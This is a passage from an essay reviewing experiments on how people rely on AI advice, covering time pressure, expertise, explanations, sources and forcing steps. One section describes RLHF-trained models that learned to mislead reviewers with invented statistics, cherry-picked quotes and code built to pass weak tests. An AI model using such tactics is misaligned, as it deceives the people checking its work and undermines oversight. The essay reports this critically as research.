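Time pressure can make people rely on the AI more or less, depending on when they see its recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency clinicians, describes two earlier experiments that varied the time people had. In one, people saw the AI's recommendation at the start, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it. In the other, people decided before seeing the recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to switch to it. In both cases, people in a hurry tended to stay with the answer they already had, which psychologists call anchoring.

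So a lack of time can lead to overreliance when the AI answers first and underreliance when the person does. Anchoring may also partly explain why Shaw and Nave's deadline lowered acceptance of the chatbot's right answers more than of its wrong ones, since participants saw each problem before they could ask the chatbot about it.

The pattern is less clear among professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an initial assessment and then saw a model's suggestion, sometimes under a countdown. They were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, wrong suggestions did not mislead them more often under the countdown. But the pathologists gave the model's advice more weight when they were short of time, and the researchers conclude that the errors caused by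 the advice were probably more severe. An overreliance rate would not capture this, because it measures whether people follow wrong advice, not how far they follow it.

The researchers also point out that a countdown isn't much like a clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

### A queue of customers

Clare Snyder, Samantha Keppler and Stephen Leider built that kind of pressure into a laboratory experiment, which they report in *Algorithm Reliance*. Participants made recommendations to customers who arrived slowly or quickly. Some had a good algorithm to advise them, some had a poor one, and some had none. The study had roughly 400 participants, according to University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

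Participants were more willing to use the advice when the algorithm was good, and also when customers arrived quickly. They took less time per customer than participants with no algorithm only when both conditions held, although everyone would have gained by working faster. In the other conditions, participants with the algorithm used its advice but still spent time deliberating over it, so it replaced little of the work. In the busy group with the good algorithm, participants sped up most in the later rounds, as they came to accept its advice by default.

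The speed advantage therefore came from a kind of standing rule, like Anna's. The rule helped people with the good algorithm, who made better recommendations than people working without one, but those with the poor algorithm did slightly worse. A heavy workload makes people more willing to follow advice, which is harmless only if they can learn whether their algorithm is good. Snyder says that workers need time to see an algorithm perform well before they will take its advice quickly. A radiologist with a long list of scans, or a developer with a pile of code to review, may not get that feedback for months.

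Workload of this kind limits both time and attention, since a long queue leaves less time for each decision and also occupies the mind. Petty and his colleagues came closer to isolating attention in 1976, when they distracted students with flashing Xs and found that weak arguments became more persuasive. In more recent work on AI, Wolczynski and colleagues treat the advice itself as part of the load. They argue that users spend some effort reconciling each piece of advice with what they already think, and that this effort adds up over a series of decisions. People who consider themselves experts keep having to judge whether to trust the AI. People who don't consider themselves experts find the task itself tiring, and the advice relieves them.

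If that is right, experts tired from evaluating the AI's advice should begin to ignore it, while tired novices should accept whatever it offers. The prediction for experts would fit the decline in acceptance that the same study observed among self-described experts.

### Knowing the rule

Time and attention help little if people don't know what to look for. The clearest test of this, which didn't involve AI, was a 2020 study by Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll. They gave 1,706 people twelve problems on which intuition tends to mislead. In one of them, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and people rank how probable it is that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. Most people rank "both" above "bank teller", although two things together can't be more probable than either alone.

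At least a day before the main test, the researchers checked whether each person knew the rule behind each problem, using questions with no tempting wrong answer. For the Linda problem, one question asked whether Sally's car was more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. In the main test, they told some people to give the first answer that came to mind, told others to reflect deeply, offered others a 50-cent bonus, and told a control group to take as long as they liked.

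People in the control group got 58.9% of the problems right. Those told to answer at once got 52.2%, those told to reflect got 61.6%, and those offered the bonus scored about two points higher than the control group. Rushing clearly lowered accuracy. The gain from reflection was small, and it disappeared after accounting for how many rules people knew.

Knowledge made a much larger difference. In the control group, people who had missed both questions about a rule solved 26.5% of the matching problems, and people who had answered both correctly solved 68.5%. Some of the gap reflects general ability, because people who knew an unrelated rule also did better than those who didn't (66.3% against 35.6%). But knowing the matching rule predicted success better than knowing the others.

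Lawson, Larrick and Soll found that the benefit of an instruction to reflect did not reliably differ between people who knew the rule and people who didn't, even though those who knew it had something to find if they looked. They found good evidence that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test gained more from knowing the rule, and weaker evidence that rushing did more harm to people who knew it. People who could use the rule had probably already taken the time they needed. This suggests that having enough time matters a good deal when people check an AI's answers, and that telling them to take more than they want may do little. However, probability problems are only one kind of task.

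An experiment in Nairobi by Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered people about a month's salary for right answers. The participants spent longer on the problems, so they were presumably trying harder, but they did no better on five of the six tasks. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of right answers rose from about 35% to 48%. This fits the experiments on motivation, where incentives helped with the reflection problems but not with the hotel reviews.

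### Experts and novices facing the same wrong answers

Experts generally seem to catch more of an AI's mistakes than novices do, but by a smaller margin than one might hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors followed it 66.0% of the time and crowd workers 75.5%. Without the AI, the two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions. Tutors may therefore have been more willing to disagree with the AI without being much better at answering the questions it got wrong.

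The crowd workers were still more accurate overall, because they followed the AI more and the AI was usually right. Most combinations of person and AI did worse than the AI alone.

A small difference is enough to produce this reversal. Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 10 wrong. At the rates above, a tutor accepts between six and seven of the wrong answers and a crowd worker between seven and eight, so the tutor corrects about one more. If she also rejects two more of the 90 right answers than the crowd worker, she gets fewer questions right overall. If the AI were wrong on 40 of the 100 questions, the same expertise would let her correct nearly four more answers than the crowd worker.

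People can also catch an AI's errors without acting on them. The experts who reviewed teaching videos with *EduPanel* noticed some of its planted errors, but they revised their own ratings of the videos about as often when the AI was wrong (21% of ratings) as when it was right (17%). Ignoring the wrong outputs was appropriate, but the experts mostly ignored the right ones too, so their skill at judging the AI had little effect on their final ratings.

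In theory, a person should follow an AI that is more accurate than she is, but people don't always do so. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images with help from an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate. One group had a reason to care about how they came across, although no money depended on it. That group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower (78.2%, against about 80.9%). They therefore lost 0.6 points of accuracy for each one-point drop in following the AI. If the AI answers they rejected were right 85% of the time, the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

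They also took no longer to decide than the other group, so there is no sign that they thought harder before rejecting the advice. An employer who watches for reviewers who "just click accept" might create the same pressure. On a task where the AI is much better than the reviewers, they would then override it more often and do worse work.

### Reviewers who ran out of time with a persuasive model

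Most of these experiments used wrong answers that the researchers had planted or that a model happened to produce. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training could make wrong answers harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people rate a model's answers and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings. Developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If the human raters make systematic mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them.

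One task was to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide. The other task was to write a program that solved a difficult coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to review each program and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct judgments, up to $9 for a program.

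The researchers ran the training in three ways. For the passages, they used a reward model trained on judgments on that same task in one version, and a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots in another. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, because reviewers in their pilot mostly wrote simple tests.

| Training | Reviewers' approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
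|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became barely more accurate. The last column shows the overreliance rate, which the researchers calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, reviewers choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

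In the ELM's terms, the reviewers were motivated but lacked the ability, so low effort doesn't explain this. Reviewers of the passages used their full three minutes in both cases. Reviewers of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten judged it less accurately.

The shortcuts that people use when they can't check everything failed on the trained models' output. On the passages, the trained models invented statistics that sounded authoritative, selected supporting quotations and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. On the programs, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers tested it instead, and the faulty programs passed the three to five tests that reviewers wrote. One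 such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the reviewer's first test.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on part of this. They examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages off so early that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage. In those cases, training could improve the model's answers only by making them more convincing. The training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

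They then repeated the general-reward training run, one of the three, with full passages and a newer model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the cut passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. They didn't rerun the other two training runs or repeat the study with human reviewers, and they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

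In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate reviewers with no time to check long documents, and that many developers cut off long inputs. They stand by their claim that the effect was unintended. The critics are more convincing about ordinary training, since one wouldn't normally train a model on questions it can't answer. But the critique doesn't change the finding that reviewers who were paid to be right, and who could consult the passage or run the program, accepted between 48% and 70% of the trained models' wrong answers.

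There is some evidence that models' language changes in a similar direction elsewhere. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and the model also used more misleading language, such as empty rhetoric and unsupported claims. On political questions, the increases were about 4% to 10%. The study did not measure whether reviewers missed more errors as a result.

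### What time and tools can fix

More time would probably have helped the reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had worked out the right answers to the passage questions, so careful readers could evidently find them. To judge the programs, reviewers needed better tests. Each problem in the benchmark came with 34 tests on average, while reviewers in the pilot wrote between two and three. Running all of a problem's tests would let a reviewer catch a faulty program without understanding its code.

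Few tasks come with a test suite, and other tools have given mixed results. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) split complex questions into steps and gave people supporting documents for each. People who worked through the steps did at least as well as the control group on the three questions where the AI's advice was misleading, but they were less accurate on the seven where it was right. Working through the steps seems to have made people doubt good advice as well as bad. One version of the procedure may also have increased their mental load, though the difference was mostly too small to be sure of.

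A tool can also suggest what a novice should check. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), non-experts judged answers from GPT-4, 75% of which were right, to questions written so that a web search wouldn't turn up the answer directly. Some of them received six AI-generated suggestions for what to research. For the wrong answers, experts thought that at least one of the six would probably point a non-expert towards the truth, but often that fewer than half would. Non-experts would then have to pick out the useful suggestions, which they are less able to do than experts.

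Suppose Dan receives an invoice in Japanese, which he can't read. Neither more time nor a bonus would help him read it. A translation program would let him compare the items with the purchase order, but he would then be relying on the translation. This helps if he can check the translation more easily than the invoice, for instance by seeing whether the numbers agree. Otherwise, he has only moved his reliance from one system to another.

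When no amount of time or help would let a person judge an answer, she can only go by the AI's record. People in the image experiment knew their AI's record, and the sensible course was to accept its answers unless they had a strong reason not to. A person who has only the record is in Anna's position, unless it shows where the AI tends to fail, so that she can send those cases to somebody else.

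However, the score in that record has to come from someone who can judge the answers or from a later event that shows whether they were right. If it comes instead from the approval of other reviewers who were as short of time or knowledge as she is, it can rise while the answers get no better, as happened in all three of Wen and colleagues' training runs.

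## Experiments on explanations: argument or cue

Developers add explanations partly to help reviewers judge individual answers, since an AI's record shows only how often it is right overall. If Dan's AI enters 20% tax on an invoice and names the rule it applied, he can look up that rule rather than work out the tax himself. But he may instead take the presence of a reason as a sign of competence, as Buçinca and colleagues suggested, and accept the figure without checking the rule. In the ELM's terms, the explanation works as an argument in the first case and as a cue in the second.

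### What each possibility predicts

Suppose people who see only an AI's answers accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The gap between the two rates, their selectivity, is 20 points. An explanation that works as an argument should make right answers more convincing and wrong ones less so. Acceptance might then move to 80% and 30%, raising selectivity to 50 points. An explanation that works as a cue should raise acceptance of both, say to 80% and 70%, and selectivity would not improve.

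Final accuracy can't show whether people treated an explanation as an argument or a cue, because anything that makes people follow the AI more will improve their results if the AI is better at the task than they are. Many early experiments had this weakness. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which people had to distinguish fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. People working alone were right 51% of the time, people with an AI that explained its predictions were right 75% of the time, and the AI alone scored 87%.

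A good argument for a wrong answer can persuade a careful reader, so poor selectivity doesn't prove that people ignored what the explanation said. Most of these experiments record only what people accepted. They show fairly well whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but much less about why explanations fail when they don't help.

### An AI no better than the people using it

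Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and people working alone were about equally accurate, so that people would gain nothing by simply following the AI. The 1,626 crowd workers in their studies judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with it saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI's prediction. For the logic questions, it was a short justification that one of the researchers had prepared.

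On the beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and the confidence score were right 89% of the time, better than the AI alone (84%) or people alone (82%). With highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. The researchers found no reliable gain from explanations on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, so the benefit when it was right and the harm when it was wrong roughly cancelled out.

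The book reviews were a partial exception, because highlighting the words behind the prediction raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people judged correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that workers who saw such obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less. If so, workers noticed the errors by reading the reviews rather than the explanations.

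The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both sides, but only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. They still had to work out which of those recommendations were wrong.

### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the study with Bansal, offer a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. It doesn't have to describe how the AI reached the answer, although researchers have put most of their effort into explanations that do.

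The highlighted path in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues is the clearest example of an explanation that lets people check the AI's answer, because a reader who follows the line can see where it crosses a wall. The check is less useful when the path is wrong, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that no valid path exists, and the reader has to search for one herself.

Fok and Weld give an example of an explanation that doesn't let people verify an AI's answer. The AI wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights a sentence in which the reviewer was wowed by the special effects. The explanation looks sound because the sentence is positive and appears in the review, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To discover the error, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

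Highlighting is sometimes useful. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in an encyclopedia they trust, the highlighted words are enough to confirm the answer. The same kind of explanation can therefore work as an argument on one question and as little more than a cue on another.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people gained as much from seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and five successes is a small number. The theory would be more convincing if the pattern held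 in experiments where researchers classified the explanations beforehand.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanation that chatbots now give by default. Their 308 participants answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. An AI called Theta answered every question, getting half of them right, and participants received no feedback. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

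| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Without explanations, selectivity was below zero because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as a cue would. The increase was larger for right answers, but acceptance of wrong answers was already so high that it had less room to rise.

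Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as an argument should. The pages were real and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding a conflict. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people did open a source for a wrong answer, they still accepted the answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

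Links can also work as a cue. People who were shown sources were more confident in their answers, including wrong ones, and some said that links made Theta more credible or that an answer without them was a red flag. People who never opened the links would have been just as reassured if the pages had been invented or irrelevant.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes", then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. In dual-process accounts, the conflict created by a contradiction like this prompts slow thinking. But only three questions had a contradictory explanation, so something else about those questions may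 have contributed to the lower acceptance.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reading these steps helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each group of 25 people saw one kind of explanation. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy rates.

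| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Summary of the model's steps | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| The model's full steps | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who read the full steps judged just as many answers correctly (60.4%). The full steps led people to accept more right answers, while the arguments for and against led them to accept fewer wrong ones, which matters more where a wrong answer does serious damage. With about 200 judgments in each group, though, even the gap between 8 and 21 points could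 easily be due to chance. The summary, which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show their users, had little effect.

Whether people find errors in a chain of reasoning depends on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's step-by-step judgment of whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. They planted one kind of error in most of the reasoning and asked the workers whether the reasoning they saw contained a mistake. When the steps contradicted each other, 69% said yes, compared with 66% for an invented detail and only 39% for a missing important step. When there was no error, 16% reported one. The experts who reviewed *EduPanel*'s output also found it harder to notice what was missing. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues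 examined six models' reasoning without planting errors.

A confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone. It made no detectable difference to how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. The question asked people to look for a mistake, so they would probably notice fewer mistakes in ordinary use.

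Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, and they suggest that agreement makes people less inclined to examine the reasoning. The causation could run the other way, because someone who finds a contradiction has a reason to reject the verdict.

### Why an explanation can make people defer

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace what happens between reading an explanation and following the AI. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then to reconsider after seeing an AI's recommendation. They altered the AI's input so that its recommendations were wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the recommendation. Over the twelve cars, people gave up a right judgment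 for a wrong recommendation about once on average, and corrected a wrong judgment about 0.6 times.

Afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the AI's workings, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the result. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent were misled less often. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and both went with being misled more often.

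These opposing effects left people who found the AI transparent more likely to switch to its recommendations, by almost the same amount whether the recommendations were wrong (0.173 in the researchers' statistical model) or right (0.174). Seeming transparent made the AI more persuasive without making people more selective. The finding about responsibility also describes the reverse of accountability, since a reviewer who thinks the AI is answerable for a mistake has less reason to look for one.

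The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational. Seeing an explanation had a raw correlation of 0.1 with being misled, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. The researchers use dual-process theory to interpret the results, but acknowledge that they didn't measure which kind of thinking people used.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people are especially likely to defer to a system that displays its reasoning steps. The steps read like a person thinking, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", so readers come to treat the system as something that can reason. They defer when they also believe that it knows more than they do. The ability to reason isn't enough on its own, since most people can reason but few would be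 trusted to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians saw explanations that conflicted with established medical facts, and some replied that "the model must know something I don't".

Their article is a theoretical argument with no new experiment. They want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers, partly because they see no evidence that such explanations help people reject wrong answers. The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment are some evidence that explanations can help. If Theta had answered yes to the question about Brazil without an explanation, nobody could have noticed that its figures pointed to no.

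Reasons may also attract people by appealing to shared values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the choice the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same choice for reasons the person cared about less. A third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite choice, for example by telling someone devoted to family that a higher salary is a way of caring for them.

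When asked which adviser they would consult, people picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. The preference faded when they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies. People also became warier as the AI's role grew. They declined to use any adviser in 12% of cases when it would only give advice and in 38% when it would act for them.

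So people don't simply choose the adviser that agrees with them. Some participants may have wanted to hear the other side, or the questionnaire may have misjudged which option they favoured. The dilemmas have no correct answers and the researchers measured preferences, so the study can't show whether people examined the reasons they liked. It does raise the possibility that people more easily accept an argument for a wrong answer if it appeals to their values.

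### What makes an explanation work as an argument

A useful test is whether the explanation would look different if the answer were wrong. With a wrong answer, a path through a maze would cross a wall, and the population figures would not add up to two thirds. Highlighted praise in a film review and a fluent paragraph about why an invoice is correct would look the same either way. Since a model can write such a paragraph for almost any answer, the explanation needs to refer to something the model didn't produce. For Dan, that could be the line of the purchase order that the invoice should match.

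Checking also has to take less work than doing the task. Dan could verify a price from a link to a forty-page contract, but a link to the clause that sets the price lets him do it in a few seconds. He still needs to know enough to recognise a mismatch. Fok and Weld find the same requirement in older research on groups, where a member with the right answer can persuade the others only if they know enough to recognise that it is right.

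Omissions are harder to deal with, because an explanation can be accurate in every line and still leave out the fact that would change the answer. Including arguments against the answer might help, and so might having the AI fill in a fixed form. If Dan's AI had to enter the order number, delivery date and tax rule for every invoice, he could see a blank where the delivery date was missing. He might not notice the same omission in a well-written paragraph.

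## Experiments that make people think before they accept

An explanation that would expose an error doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened the sources that could have exposed the AI's errors. If Dan approves an invoice without looking at the matching purchase order line his AI shows him, his company could change the software so that he has to do something before approving, such as enter the price himself. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function.

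### Forcing steps in medicine

Engineers had long used the term "forcing function" for a physical constraint on behaviour, such as a microwave oven stopping when someone opens the door so that nobody can reach into it while it is running. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed a mental equivalent for doctors. Buçinca and colleagues, who adapted the idea to AI advice, explain that diagnostic errors often come from bias and from putting the facts together badly, not from a lack of knowledge. Medical schools can warn students about typical mistakes in advance, whereas a forcing function takes effect at the moment of decision. It might be a checklist, a pause before the doctor settles on a diagnosis, or a rule that she must rule out an alternative. A doctor who suspects indigestion in a patient with chest pain might have to rule out a heart attack before sending him home. Studies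 that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

The comparison with the microwave is limited because a designer can make people complete a step but can't make them think about it. Opening the microwave door cuts the power whatever the cook has in mind, but a doctor can tick every box on a checklist while thinking about something else.

### Replacing one food in a meal

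Buçinca and colleagues showed American crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to cut the carbohydrates. For each meal, people picked the food with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing each from a separate list of about ten. Someone who guessed would find the right food about one time in ten and make the best full decision about one time in a hundred.

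The researchers simulated an AI that gave correct advice for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the food with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the food with the second most, which contained little. It also listed the foods it had recognised, so a person could find the mistake by checking the list against the photograph and noticing that, say, the rice was missing.

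Some people worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave figures for the carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs offered the same suggestion and explanation. One hid them until the person clicked a button, another made people decide first and then let them revise their answer, and the third made them wait 30 seconds behind a message saying that the AI was processing the image.

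| Measure | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with a forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the food to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the food to replace, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Made the best full decision, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best full decision, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of food | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the right food only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI on the same meals. Forcing raised the figure to 27%, recovering a little under half of the loss. With or without forcing, people rejected the AI's wrong choice but picked another wrong food about a quarter of the time.

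Over all the meals, people did no better with forcing than without it, so something must have offset the gain they made when the AI was wrong. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the right food about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time if they went through a forced step. This estimate is rough and the gap could be chance, but people who stopped to think may also have rejected some good advice. One suggestion in four was wrong in this experiment, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong about one meal in ten, the same figures imply that people with a forced step would have done two or three percentage points worse than people without one.

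The researchers recruited 260 people but analysed 199. They dropped 12 who had seen only other designs, and 49 who had chosen foods that weren't on the plate for more than 55% of the questions. None of those 49 got any answers right, so they were probably not trying. But people like them most need a forcing step, and the results don't show whether it would have made them think.

Each person used two designs and saw only three wrong suggestions with each, too few to measure how any one person behaved. The researchers found no differences among the three forcing designs, but they could have detected only a large one. The experiment therefore can't show whether people benefited from the wait itself or from having an answer in mind when the AI's suggestion appeared. It also can't test the cost-benefit account's prediction that a wait should do little because accepting the answer afterwards takes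 no extra effort.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least liked the designs that worked best. Their evidence is correlational. People who did well when the AI's suggestions were wrong tended to trust the system less and to be less keen to use it often. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and simple explanations 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs more complex, but no more difficult to work with.

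### Who gains from a forced step

The same experiment included four questions from the Need for Cognition scale, and the researchers split participants at the median score. The table shows how often each half was right when the AI was wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with a forced step |
|---|---|---|
| High Need for Cognition: found the food | 8% | 29% |
| Low Need for Cognition: found the food | 9% | 26% |
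| High Need for Cognition: best full decision | 2% | 11% |
| Low Need for Cognition: best full decision | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing gave a larger benefit to people who enjoy thinking, and they warn that it could widen the gap between them and others. Both halves of the sample improved by similar amounts at finding the food. In the full decision, the gain was statistically significant for the half that scored higher on enjoyment of thinking but not for the other half. This doesn't show that one half gained more, because a gain of three points is hard to detect with about 100 people and so few wrong suggestions.

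The low scorers also did worse on the task overall, making the best full decision for 23% of the meals, compared with 44% for the high scorers. They may have gained less because they knew less about food, in which case the limit was ability rather than motivation.

Without forcing, the high scorers followed the AI's wrong choice of food 77% of the time and the low scorers 50%. The low scorers found the right food no more often, and much of the difference came from their choosing a different wrong food (38% of the time, against 16% for the high scorers), so the gap doesn't show that people who dislike thinking were more careful.

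The high scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than simple explanations, while the low scorers rated them about the same. People who enjoy thinking may resent a system that tells them when to think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing designs might suit people less inclined to think, because these people seem willing to tolerate them.

### Asking for a reason

People can spend a 30-second wait thinking about anything, so some researchers have tried telling them what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such prompts in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants spent about an hour on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan that GPT-4o had written and a draft based on it. The researchers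 planted a flaw in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and the drafts repeated it. Participants rated how ready the work was, worked through the prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers read to see who had caught the flaw.

One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI must have assumed, by picking an option or writing their own answer. Another had to name the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

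People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest flaws, and people who answered the what-if questions missed the most, slightly more than people who just clicked "Proceed". The assumptions and what-if groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the "Proceed" group, so the simple comparisons don't show that either prompt is better than none.

The paper's simple tests treated five answers from one person as if they came from five people, so the researchers also ran a statistical model that corrects for this. In the model's results, the four groups ranked in exactly the opposite order on accuracy, with the assumptions group significantly less accurate than the group with no prompt. People also did better on flawed drafts than on sound ones in the model, although the raw scores show the reverse. One possible explanation is that the researchers coded right answers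 as wrong in the model. If so, its results would favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt. As published, the two analyses contradict each other, so it is safest to treat the benefit as unproven.

People who had to answer both kinds of question rated the prompts more helpful than people who answered only one kind, but were not reliably better at catching flaws. In interviews with 12 other people, some had read only the draft, and the questions prompted them to go back to steps in the plan and source documents they had skipped. One said the what-if questions interrupted their train of thought.

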